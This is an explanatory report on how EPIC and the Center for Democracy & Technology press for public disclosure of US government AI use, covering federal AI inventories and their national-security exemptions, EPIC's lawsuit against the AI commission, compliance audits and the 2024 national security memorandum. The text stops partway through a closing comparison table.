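# EPIC and the Center for Democracy &amp; Technology on transparency for national-security AI

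## What federal AI inventories must list and what they may leave out

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) are civil-liberties groups in Washington that press the US government to disclose how it uses artificial intelligence, including in intelligence, defence and border security. Much of their argument with officials concerns AI use-case inventories, which are agencies' yearly lists of the ways they use or plan to use AI. Each agency publishes all or part of its list. Civilian agencies such as Veterans Affairs disclose hundreds of uses this way. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list any, and border and law-enforcement agencies fall in between.

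EPIC is a non-profit privacy research and advocacy centre founded in 1994. Its staff comment on proposed rules and testify to Congress, as most such groups do. Its lawyers also request government records, sue when an agency refuses or stalls, and publish what they obtain. In 2019 EPIC sued a national-security commission on AI, and it later checked whether agencies were following the inventory rules.

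CDT, also a non-profit founded in 1994, concentrates on policy advice. Its staff write recommendations for Congress, the White House, agencies and technology companies, and analyse what agencies disclose. It fairly often files briefs in other people's court cases but rarely files lawsuits of its own.

### The rules from 2020 to 2025

President Trump started the inventories in December 2020 with Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020). He ordered agencies to list their "non-classified and non-sensitive" AI uses every year and to publish the lists as far as law and policy allowed. The order did not apply to the Defense Department, or to agencies and components whose work lies wholly within the intelligence community (the offices that carry out US intelligence work). It also left out AI used "in whole or in part" in defence or national security systems, which are government information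 systems that serve intelligence, military or classified functions. A system qualified if it met the statutory definition "or as determined by the agency", which gave agencies room to decide for themselves.

Two years later, Congress required the inventories by law. The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) directs the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies' use of AI, to require every agency head to keep an inventory and make it public "to the extent practicable". The requirement lasts five years, so it expires in early 2028 unless Congress renews it.

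The Act has fewer exemptions than the executive order. Its inventory section does not apply to the Defense Department, and no part of the law applies to the intelligence community. The Act has no exemption for national security systems as such. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, told senators in the statement *AI Insight Forum* (2023) that "three interlocking sets of rules" kept national-security AI out of public view. Patel attributed the exception for national security systems to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but Trump's 2020 order already contained it. Because the exception came from the White House and not from Congress, a president or an OMB director could narrow it without new legislation.

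OMB's director, Shalanda Young (2024), issued detailed instructions in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known as M-24-10. She required agencies to mark which of their AI uses affected people's rights or safety. For those uses, agencies had to adopt minimum safeguards by December 1, 2024, or stop using the AI. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard if applying it would raise overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Patel had complained that the draft left waivers unpublished, and in the final version Young required a public summary of each one.

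Russell Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced that memorandum in April 2025. It kept the yearly inventories and the waivers, and merged the rights and safety categories into one, high-impact AI. Both memoranda exclude national security systems, in identical words.

### What an entry contains

An inventory is a spreadsheet with one row per use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the columns for the most recent round, which include the tool's name, the bureau that uses it, its stage of development, the problem it addresses and the outputs it produces. Depending on how far along the use is, the agency adds a start date, the vendor, a description of the training data, and whether the tool involves personal information that the agency holds. Agencies may report twenty everyday uses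 in bulk, such as transcribing meetings or generating code, unless a particular use is high-impact. They can leave out research unless it is meant to produce an application for the agency or already influences decisions about individuals.

Agencies answer nine more questions about each fully deployed high-impact use, including whether they have tested the tool, whether they have completed an impact assessment, and whether an affected person can appeal. Seven of the nine are multiple choice, so a reader can learn that an agency reports having tested a face-matching tool, but not how often the tool was wrong.

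Under Vought's definition, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that affect rights, access to services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets in a legal, binding, material or otherwise significant way. This applies even if a human makes the final decision. Agencies must also presume that AI is high-impact when it is used for certain listed purposes, including biometric identification in law enforcement and risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry.

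The presumption has become easier to rebut. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a listed use fell outside the definition. The officer had to base that decision on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make this decision by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees it on request.

The words "principal basis" matter a good deal, because a tool can be used in a listed activity without its output being the main basis for any decision. Pre-employment screening for federal jobs is on the list, yet the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Agencies classify their own tools. They reported 445 high-impact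 uses in the 2025 inventories, according to GovExec (2026), but the accuracy of that count depends on their classifications. One agency's inspector general has called for better classifications, as FedScoop reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Auditors had also found incomplete and inaccurate inventory data by December 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

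### Four ways off the public list

**National security systems.** Section 3552(b)(6) of title 44 of the US Code defines a national security system as an information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on its behalf, and that meets at least one of these tests:

- its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities;
- it involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
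- it involves command and control of military forces;
- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system;
- it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, and is not for routine business such as payroll, finance, logistics or personnel management;
- it is under the protection, at all times, of procedures for classified information.

A system can qualify as a national security system whichever department owns it, including Homeland Security or Justice. OMB's 2025 guidance exempts AI when it serves as part of a national security system or when the intelligence community uses it. The exemption applies to uses rather than products, so the same software could appear in an inventory for one job and be left out for another. The guidance also does not require agencies to report exempt uses to OMB, so there may be no inventory entry to withhold.

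The **intelligence community** exemption covers whole agencies, such as the CIA and the NSA, and offices inside civilian departments, such as Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis. AI tools used by that office therefore don't appear in the inventories. Patel described how the office compiled dossiers on racial-justice protesters in 2020 and deployed Tangles, a tool marketed as using AI to infer sentiment and map people's online connections.

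The Act exempts the Defense Department from the inventory, even for uses that don't involve a national security system. M-24-10 partly made up for this by requiring the department to publish yearly totals for uses within the memorandum's scope, including how many affected rights or safety and whether they met the minimum safeguards. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) repeated the requirement. Neither M-25-21 nor the 2025 guidance includes it.

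**Protected information.** The agency reports the use to OMB but removes it from the public version because disclosure would conflict with law or government-wide policy. Sensitive law-enforcement information is the obvious example. The written rules bar an agency from withholding an entry to hide law-breaking or avoid embarrassment, and if only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. In 2024 agencies also had to justify each withholding and include the withheld uses in their published totals. The 2025 guidance has neither requirement. Its form still has a question about whether to withhold a use, but no longer includes the follow-up, "If yes, why?"

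Officials defend the exclusion for national security systems by saying that other policies govern them. Vought cited the Defense Department's responsible-AI strategy, its directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence community's ethics principles, much as Young had. That is a fair answer to the charge that nobody manages the risks, but not to the complaint about transparency, because none of the three requires an agency to publish a list of its AI uses.

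### A hypothetical tool at a port of entry

In an invented example, an officer of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of Homeland Security that staffs ports of entry, photographs each arriving traveller. Software compares the face with stored photographs, and the officer relies mainly on the result to decide whom to admit and whom to question further.

CBP is not an element of the intelligence community, so by default the tool belongs in Homeland Security's inventory. It would have been simple to classify under M-24-10, whose list of presumed uses included determining "border access" through biometrics, but M-25-21 omits those words. The tool might still come under biometric identification in law enforcement, or under one-to-many identification (searching one face against many) in publicly accessible spaces. If it only checked travellers against their own passport photographs, the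 one-to-many category would not apply, and the department could argue that routine inspection is not law enforcement. That would leave the general definition, which should still cover a match that largely decides who gets in. M-24-10 also required agencies to notify people who interact with such a tool and are likely to be affected by it, but the minimum practices no longer include this.

What the public would see depends on where the tool sits:

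| Position of the hypothetical tool | Public record under M-24-10 | Public record under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| In CBP's ordinary inspection system | An entry, with answers about safeguards | An entry, with answers about safeguards once fully deployed |
| In the same system, with the whole entry withheld as sensitive law-enforcement information | One more in a published total | Nothing, unless officials waive a safeguard; then it adds to a count of waivers |
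| As a component of a classified watchlist system | Nothing | Nothing |
| In Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis | Nothing | Nothing |
| In the Defense Department, outside any national security system | One more in a published total | Nothing, unless officials waive a safeguard |

An entry missing from the inventory might mean that the tool does not exist, that the department withheld the entry, or that the tool belongs to a classified system. Neither a traveller in front of a camera nor someone reading the inventory could tell which.

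### How FOIA and FACA differ from an inventory

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them or rely on one of nine exemptions, including those for classified information and some law-enforcement material. The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA are all subject to it. A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the agency must justify what it withheld, usually by describing the documents and giving the reason for withholding each one. The judge can also read the documents in private.

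A requester who sues gets a ruling, but national-security cases are still hard to win. Judges tend to defer to officials' sworn accounts of the harm that release would do, and an agency may sometimes refuse to confirm that a record exists.

An omission from an inventory is much harder to challenge in court. Trump's 2020 order states that it creates no enforceable right, both OMB memoranda disclaim any rights for the public, and the Advancing American AI Act does not provide for private lawsuits. A plaintiff could try to sue under general administrative law, but would first need some reason to think that a particular tool existed and was missing from the inventory.

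FOIA requests can sometimes reveal what a public inventory omits. If Homeland Security withheld the face-matching entry from its public list, the entry would still be in the version it sent to OMB. EPIC could request that version and challenge the redactions. If the tool were part of a classified watchlist system, there might be no entry, and EPIC would have to request contracts or test reports instead, describing them well enough for an official to find them.

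Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a committee that includes outsiders and advises the president or an agency must generally announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available. It can close a meeting to discuss classified matters. Committees that serve the CIA are exempt. One that serves the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is exempt only if the Director determines that, for reasons of national security, it cannot comply. FACA contains no right to sue, so challengers have to bring their cases under other statutes. FACA is relevant to AI inventories because outside advice shaped the inventory rules. In the 2022 Act, Congress told OMB to consider the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence when drafting its guidance to agencies. EPIC had sued the commission in 2019 to get its records and open its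 meetings.

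## EPIC's lawsuit and its checks on agencies, 2019 to 2024

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to advise lawmakers and the president on AI for defence and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, whose 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commission began meeting in March 2019. It gave no public notice of its meetings, did not let the public attend and published no minutes.

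### The case against the commission

In February 2019 EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. The department said it could not answer within FOIA's 20-day limit and refused to expedite the request. EPIC asked the commission directly on September 11 and received only an acknowledgement. On September 27 it sued the commission, Schmidt and the department. By then, according to EPIC's complaint, the commission had held at least 13 meetings and heard more than 100 briefings.

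EPIC also sought a preliminary injunction to make both bodies process its FOIA requests faster. Judge Trevor McFadden refused on October 16 because EPIC had not shown that delay would cause it irreparable harm. But he learned at the hearing that the commission had no system for handling FOIA requests and that the government thought FOIA did not apply to the commission. He ordered both sides to argue that question on a fast schedule.

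In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for EPIC on December 3, 2019, holding that the commission was subject to FOIA. FOIA applies to agencies, which Congress has defined since 1974 to include any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had placed the commission in that category. The 2018 law that created the AI commission also created a commission on cyberspace and expressly exempted it from FOIA. McFadden took this as strong evidence that Congress meant FOIA to cover the AI commission.

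The government asked the judge not to apply the definition literally. It argued that treating the commission as part of the executive branch would raise a separation-of-powers problem, because leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners. To avoid that problem, it said, the judge should apply a test from a 1971 case and ask whether the commission had "substantial independent authority". Under that test, the government argued, the commission would not be subject to FOIA because it could only make recommendations.

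McFadden wrote that judges may read a statute to avoid a constitutional problem only when its words are ambiguous, and he found these words unambiguous. He compared the government to "a stranger offering candy to a child". The federal appeals court in Washington had already read the same words literally in a 1990 case about a nuclear safety board. Since 1974, courts had used the older test mainly to exempt the president's close advisers from FOIA, and the government itself had stressed that the president did not control this commission.

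That gave EPIC a right to existing records, but to attend meetings it needed FACA. Having lost on FOIA, the government argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this argument in June 2020 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He explained that the Administrative Procedure Act defines an agency more narrowly than FOIA does and covers only bodies with substantial independent authority. The commission was an agency under FOIA alone. The cases the government cited concerned the narrower definition, so they did not prevent a purely advisory body from being subject to both FOIA and FACA.

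The government also argued that the two laws would conflict, since FOIA lets agencies withhold internal deliberations and FACA generally opens a committee's papers. McFadden answered that FACA incorporates FOIA's exemptions. Finally, the government argued that FACA didn't cover the commission, because the law excludes committees made up entirely of full-time or "permanent part-time" federal employees. McFadden found that the commission's members were neither permanent nor part-time, since Congress had made the commission temporary and its members had other jobs and met irregularly.

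Under this reasoning, the commission fell outside the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of an agency, so McFadden dismissed all of EPIC's claims under that Act. For the FACA claims, he relied on the mandamus statute, which lets a court order officials to carry out a clear legal duty, and held that the commission had to follow FACA's rules on open meetings and records.

Both victories depended on the wording of the law that created the commission. Congress could exempt a future commission in one sentence, as it had done for the cyberspace commission. McFadden also did not have to decide whether the government could keep a particular document secret, a question on which judges usually defer to officials.

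### What EPIC got

The commission agreed to expedite EPIC's request and sent the first 105 pages in January 2020, four months after EPIC sued. EPIC had waited nearly five years for an earlier national-security record. As EPIC recounts in *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), it asked the NSA in June 2009 for NSPD-54, a secret cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush had issued the year before. A district judge held that the directive was not an agency record under FOIA. EPIC appealed, and the NSA released the directive with minor redactions in June 2014, before the appeals court ruled.

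In March 2020 the court ordered the AI commission to process 800 pages a month. The commission made 14 releases by February 2021, which EPIC posted with short descriptions. Much of the material concerned how the commission worked. It included working-group papers and commissioners' emails, and showed that Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure on a form that seldom exceeds a dozen pages. EPIC also obtained an email exchange, with the correspondents' names redacted, about a footnote in which the commission had criticised the European Union's data-protection law. In its descriptions EPIC identifies no AI system that a defence or intelligence agency was using.

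EPIC announced one release by quoting an internal report that called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. The phrase is poor evidence of what the commissioners wanted, because the report was an unattributed paper about China that also called the consequences of China's AI use "draconian". EPIC also found only one reference to AI's privacy risks in the first working-group papers it received. This is better evidence, although the commission had published privacy recommendations for COVID-19 contact tracing earlier the same month.

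The commission held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020, sixteen months after its first closed meeting. It had invited public comments in late May, three days before McFadden's ruling on FACA. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the rulings came in time to matter because Congress had extended the commission to October 2021.

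EPIC used the comment period to ask for binding limits on the government's use of AI, and warned that the commission could not "simply kick the can down the road". The commissioners approved their final report at a public meeting on March 1, 2021. They recommended risk and impact assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, a task force to propose legal restrictions, and AI oversight powers for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. EPIC's lawsuit had won it access to the commission, but the commissioners proposed none of the binding limits that EPIC wanted Congress to enact, and they did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. In July 2021 EPIC settled its remaining claim, for legal fees, and EPIC notes that the commission disbanded that October.

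### Missed deadlines and incomplete inventories

EPIC then began checking whether agencies had published what presidents had ordered them to. In *Two key AI transparency measures from Executive Orders remain largely unfulfilled*, EPIC counsel Ben Winters (2022) looked at two orders from President Trump's first term. Under the 2019 order, agencies with regulatory powers had until May 2021 to publish plans for regulating AI. Winters found only four plans. Those from Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs had some content, the Energy Department's was empty, and the US Agency for International Development's contained nothing relevant. EPIC had also requested the plans from OMB under FOIA, but OMB had not produced them.

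Winters said the 2020 order required agencies to complete their first inventories by December 2021. In January 2022 he reported that agencies had not made them public. He did not say how many agencies he had checked, and the deadline was open to argument because the council of federal chief information officers had issued its instructions late and gave agencies until March 2022. In *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency*, Winters (2022) reported that by August some agencies had posted inventories, but a majority still had not met most of the deadlines.

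Three Stanford researchers did a more systematic search that autumn for *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023). They looked for each agency's inventory at the prescribed web address, through a general web search, on the agency's own site and in the government's AI.gov library. They found none for 168 of the 220 agencies that the 2020 order might cover. Many of those agencies may have had no AI to report, so they also looked at 49 that an earlier survey had identified as AI users, and found no inventory for 23 (47%) of them. They found regulatory plans at only 5 of 41 agencies: the four on Winters's list and the Environmental Protection Agency. Winters's main finding therefore holds up well, although his method was informal.

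Lawrence and colleagues thought the most likely causes were a shortage of expertise and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions about what counted as AI and which agencies had to report. They did not rule out other causes, such as agencies doubting that orders from a departing president would last. After the researchers released an early version of their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted inventories or explanations.

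Agencies' accounts fit this explanation fairly well. In FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*, an OMB spokesperson acknowledged problems with reporting and said that small agencies were taking part for the first time in 2023. The Selective Service System, which registers people for a possible draft, said it was still assessing what AI it had and needed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, had compiled a list but was reviewing the list for security because the utility runs critical infrastructure.

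GAO examined the inventories' contents in a December 2023 audit of 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned AI uses in total, of which about 200 were in operation. Five gave complete information for every use. The other 15 left gaps or made errors, such as omitting how far along a project was, and two had listed tools that they later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Ten agencies agreed with theirs, and OMB disputed one of its two recommendations, saying a new executive order had overtaken it.

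### What agencies left out

A missing entry in an inventory is harder for an auditor to spot than a blank column. Lawrence and colleagues found that Homeland Security's inventory omitted the Traveler Verification Service, a face-matching system that Customs and Border Protection uses to check people entering and leaving the country. But the border agency had a public website about the system and had published six privacy assessments of its biometric entry and exit programme, so poor coordination seems a likelier explanation than secrecy.

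Homeland Security added facial-comparison tools to its inventory in November 2023. Winters told FedScoop that the lack of promptness and completeness was "concerning", and EPIC reposted his comments under the headline *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023). He also hoped that OMB's forthcoming guidance would not broadly exempt "national security" tools. The final version, M-24-10, excluded national security systems. Homeland Security had accepted GAO's recommendation to correct its inventory and sent GAO the 2023 version as evidence, but GAO found gaps remained.

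The Justice Department's omissions were more deliberate. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, described them in *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). The department's 2022 inventory was one page long and listed a single FBI tool, for sorting tips about crimes. It omitted face recognition, which the FBI had used for almost a decade and which the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US Marshals and the federal firearms bureau also used. The department added a few entries in 2023 but still left out face recognition.

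GAO had nevertheless found that the Justice Department met every inventory requirement. When asked why, GAO told the committee that the department had classed these programmes as "sensitive", a decision that nobody outside the department reviewed. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, had described the same weakness to FedScoop, saying that agencies interpret the exemptions themselves and "the public can't easily test those withholdings like they can under the FOIA".

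NAIAC recommended that law-enforcement agencies start from a strong presumption of disclosure. Agencies could withhold details that would substantially undermine an ongoing investigation or endanger people, but they could not hide that they use a type of tool. An agency's chief AI officer would have to approve each exclusion, subject to oversight. The committee pointed out that the FBI had already described its face recognition in a published privacy assessment.

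The recommendation is useful support for EPIC because it came from a varied group. The subcommittee included a Miami assistant police chief, the head of AI at Palantir, which is a government contractor, and a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union. The recommendation is not fully independent of the Stanford study, since Daniel Ho sat on the full committee and the recommendation cites his earlier work. It also does not settle the question for intelligence agencies. The committee found it hard to imagine a law-enforcement tool whose existence had to stay secret, but it explicitly distinguished police work from national security.

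### The 2024 compliance plans

M-24-10 gave agencies until September 23, 2024 to publish either a plan for complying with it or a statement that they neither used AI nor expected to. In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, Mayu Tobin-Miyaji (2024) reported for EPIC that only about half the agencies met the deadline. By November, EPIC had found plans from 31 of 50 agencies. Tobin-Miyaji did not say how EPIC chose the 50 or whether any of the other 19 had published a statement instead, so some of those 19 may have complied.

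EPIC read all 31 plans and found one thing to praise. Many agencies had adopted the voluntary risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which could make their practices more consistent. Its four criticisms were as follows:

- **The plans were vague.** The Securities and Exchange Commission, asked to describe barriers to responsible AI use, said it would set up a working group to identify them.
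- **Inventory entries explained too little.** Agencies described the technology but often not its purpose or its users.
- **Plans sent readers to other documents, some of them not public.** Homeland Security's 13-page plan relied on another 41 pages of policy.
- **Agencies concentrated on hiring people to build AI.** The Transportation Department's section on staff did not mention people to evaluate it.

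Tobin-Miyaji then compared some plans with the agencies' existing inventories. Veterans Affairs had listed an app that runs in the background on veterans' phones and tracks which other apps they use and for how long. Tobin-Miyaji learned from a 2021 press release that the app compares this data with data from people with conditions such as depression, and might help diagnose the user. The Social Security Administration had listed Insight, which alerts staff to possible problems in disability decisions. In a survey by the agency's inspector general, 20% of the staff who used Insight reported inaccurate alerts. Neither agency mentioned its tool in its compliance plan.

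The State Department had listed SentiBERTIQ, a program, trained on 2.2 million tweets, that labels the sentiment of text. The department did not explain whose writing it analysed or what it did with the results.

These examples show that someone reading the inventories could miss a lot about tools that affect people. They are weaker evidence for EPIC's further suggestion that Veterans Affairs and Social Security either did not realise their tools affected people's rights or were hiding it. M-24-10 required agencies to identify such uses in their next inventories, which were not due until December, and the compliance plans had a different purpose.

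EPIC had asked OMB, while it was drafting M-24-10, to require at least seven items in every inventory entry:

1. the system's name;
2. its intended uses and limitations;
3. all the data it needs as input;
4. whether it is generative AI;
5. the methods and results of all testing since the previous inventory;
6. any completed incident reports;
7. documents on how the agency developed or bought it, including vendors, data sources and contracts.

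The items on testing and incidents would have been the most useful, because they would have let outsiders judge whether a tool works. OMB did not adopt the full list, and Tobin-Miyaji urged it to reconsider.

EPIC's examples are mostly civilian. The 31 plans included the Defense Department's, but Tobin-Miyaji did not discuss it, and none came from the CIA or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The outside studies do not fill this gap. Lawrence and colleagues excluded defense and intelligence agencies because the 2020 order exempted them, and GAO left out the Defense Department because it had recently published separate reports on the department's AI.

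## The 2024 national security memorandum: what the groups asked for and what they got

M-24-10 left AI in national security systems to a separate document. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave officials 270 days to write a national security memorandum, which made it due in late July 2024. Civil-liberties groups set out what they wanted in it in the months before that deadline.

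Jake Laperruque, deputy director of CDT's security and surveillance project, presented the group's position to the House homeland security committee in May. *Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (2024) recommended M-24-10 as the baseline for the new memorandum. CDT also wanted independent experts to test AI before agencies bought it and regularly afterwards, a human to approve any action that might affect someone's rights, such as putting a person under surveillance, and a ban on systems that try to predict whether an individual will commit crimes. Laperruque accepted that transparency would be harder where "secrecy is the norm", but said this "cannot be an excuse for inaction".

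### The July 2024 letter

In July EPIC, CDT and ten other organisations wrote jointly to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Bruce Reed, a deputy White House chief of staff. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and the Brennan Center also signed. The Brennan Center published the letter as *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories complained that the public knew little about the AI that Homeland Security, the FBI, the NSA and the CIA were using. They asked for M-24-10 as the baseline and, at a minimum, for:

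- a process for telling the public which systems the memorandum covered, how agencies used AI in them and what safeguards applied, including declassification review (officials rereading secret documents to see what they can release) and unclassified summaries;
- regular, substantive reports to congressional committees and to executive bodies including PCLOB;
- waivers only where strictly necessary, and only for a limited time;
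- outside oversight, from either a stronger PCLOB or an equivalent body;
- standards for assessment, testing and procurement that matched M-24-10;
- bans or heavy restrictions on the most dangerous uses.

The last item covered mass surveillance, choosing targets for military strikes, emotion recognition, profiling and risk scoring, tracking protected activities such as speech, predictive policing, social media monitoring and immigration enforcement. The signatories did not say which of these they would ban and which they would only restrict. "Immigration enforcement" could cover anything from translating a form to selecting people for deportation.

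The groups asked for less disclosure than EPIC had sought in M-24-10. EPIC had wanted every public inventory entry to include test results and incident reports. The joint letter's proposal would have let agencies keep documents secret and publish summaries of them.

The signatories wanted matching standards partly because the same AI may serve both ordinary enforcement and national security. They gave monitoring at ports of entry as an example. If the national-security rules were weaker, an agency could avoid the stricter ones by labeling a tool as one for national security.

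The groups' civil-rights argument started from the decisions agencies wanted AI to support, such as whom to watch, put on a watchlist or search at the border. Many of the programmes behind these decisions already fell disproportionately on immigrants and on racial and religious minorities. The signatories said that many had vague standards and that nobody had meaningfully tested whether they worked. AI would let agencies apply the same judgments to more people and make the reasons harder to see. A person wrongly refused a government benefit usually knows it, but someone under surveillance may never find out, so complaints are less likely to reveal mistakes.

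The letter did not give figures, but Laperruque had cited a National Institute of Standards and Technology study which found that the worst face-recognition systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. That is strong evidence about those systems. But Laperruque also said that accuracy varied widely between systems, so the study doesn't show how well the intelligence agencies' own tools perform. Assessing those tools would require the kind of information the groups were asking for.

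### EPIC's questions for PCLOB

PCLOB was separately studying AI in counterterrorism and had asked for public comments. EPIC's reply, written by Jeramie Scott and Maria Villegas Bravo and submitted on July 1, went further than the joint letter in several ways. EPIC (2024) said that agencies should not use face recognition for surveillance at all, where the letter would have accepted heavy restrictions. It also gave PCLOB more than 30 questions to investigate, including:

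- whether the intelligence community had a list of all the AI systems it used;
- whether the people testing those systems were independent auditors with the right security clearances;
- how often human reviewers overrode an AI output, and whether supervisors checked the logs;
- which person was liable when a decision that relied on AI turned out to be wrong;
- whether agencies followed Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination in federally funded programmes, when they paid for AI research.

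The question about overrides is particularly useful because an agency can truthfully say that a human reviews every result even if the reviewers approve nearly all of them without much thought. The override rate would help show whether that was happening.

EPIC also explained how existing bias could enter new tools. Intelligence databases focus heavily on Muslims, and arrest records reflect years of heavier policing in Black and low-income areas. A model trained on such records would tend to flag the same groups. EPIC thought it very likely that agencies trained AI on these databases, but had no direct evidence.

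To show why agencies should not supervise themselves, EPIC cited a report on intelligence agencies' purchases of commercial data about people. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had partly declassified the report after an EPIC FOIA request. It found no overarching rules for the purchases, and the Director's office did not know how much data the agencies were buying. This is good evidence because the criticism came from a panel advising the Director. EPIC's discussion of SKYNET, an NSA program that analysed Pakistani phone records to identify terrorists, is weaker. It relied on a data scientist's reading of the public material, and EPIC acknowledged that it did not know whether SKYNET had replaced human judgment or only assisted it.

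EPIC was equally critical of the intelligence community's AI ethics principles, which OMB had cited when it excluded national security systems from M-24-10. EPIC said the principles were too general to constrain an agency and lacked any means of enforcement.

### What the memorandum and the Framework required

Biden issued NSM-25 on October 24, 2024, about three months late. The unclassified text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), called for a companion document "as consistent as possible" with OMB's rules. The White House published that document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, the same day. From then on, every federal use of AI fell under either M-24-10 or the Framework, which applied to existing tools as well as new ones.

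**Prohibited uses.** The Framework listed nine. Agencies could not use AI to:

1. profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional or other legal rights;
2. unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
3. unlawfully disadvantage people because of race, religion, sex or similar characteristics;
4. infer a person's emotional state, except for "a lawful and justified reason";
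5. infer religion, race, sexual orientation or political identity from biometrics alone;
6. estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
7. make the final decision on someone's immigration status or admission to the country;
8. circulate intelligence analysis based only on AI output without a sufficient warning;
9. remove humans from actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

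Several of these bans prohibited very little. The second and third covered only conduct that was already unlawful. In Just Security's collection of expert reactions, *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, Patel and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU both criticised the word "solely" in the first. An agency that wants to track a protester can usually cite another reason, and the ban would then not apply.

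**High-impact uses** were those in which AI output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to rights, safety, national security or democratic values. Agencies had to presume a use was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, including labelling someone a suspected terrorist, deciding a person's immigration classification, and tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action. The activities on M-24-10's list also counted if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Defense Department directive.

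Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to assess its benefits, risks and data, test it in realistic conditions, check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups where relevant, and train its operators. It then had to keep monitoring the tool. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. The tool also had to be independently evaluated "to the extent practicable", but the agency's own chief AI officer could do the evaluation. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until April 2025, three months into the next presidency. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026.

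If AI informed an adverse employment decision about government staff, such as refusing someone access to classified information, the Framework required the agency to tell the person, as far as the law allowed, and to offer a way to dispute the decision where practicable. It had no such requirement for members of the public, such as travellers or immigrants. Toomey contrasted this with M-24-10, which provided for notice and redress.

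Each agency had to compile an annual inventory of its high-impact AI uses, listing their purposes, benefits and risks, and how it was managing those risks. The inventory went to the agency's head and the national security adviser. FedScoop reported in *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead* that agencies did not have to publish any of it, whereas civilian inventories had to be published.

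A chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year and renew the waiver without limit. The officer had to justify the waiver in writing, either on much the same grounds as in M-24-10 or because the safeguard would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to notify the department's head and the national security adviser within three days.

Each year, the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the heads of other departments had to publish the number of waivers and how many were still active. Departments that added their own prohibited or high-impact categories had to publish those lists, but could put sensitive entries in a classified annex. Privacy and civil-liberties officers had to report on AI oversight at least once a year and release as much of the report as secrecy rules allowed.

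Suppose the face-matching tool in the earlier port-of-entry example is part of a classified watchlist system. M-24-10 would not have applied to it at all. The Framework would have presumed it high-impact, so Homeland Security would have had to test it, check its error rates for different groups and report it to the national security adviser. An officer would have had to make the final decision on admission. But the traveller would still not have known the tool existed, and the public would at most have seen the yearly count of waivers rise by one.

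### How the result compared with the demands

| What the July letter asked for | What the Framework provided |
|---|---|
| Public disclosure of covered systems and how agencies use AI in them | No such requirement; inventories stayed inside the government |
| Declassification review and unclassified summaries | No review of AI records; oversight reports were to be unclassified as far as practicable |
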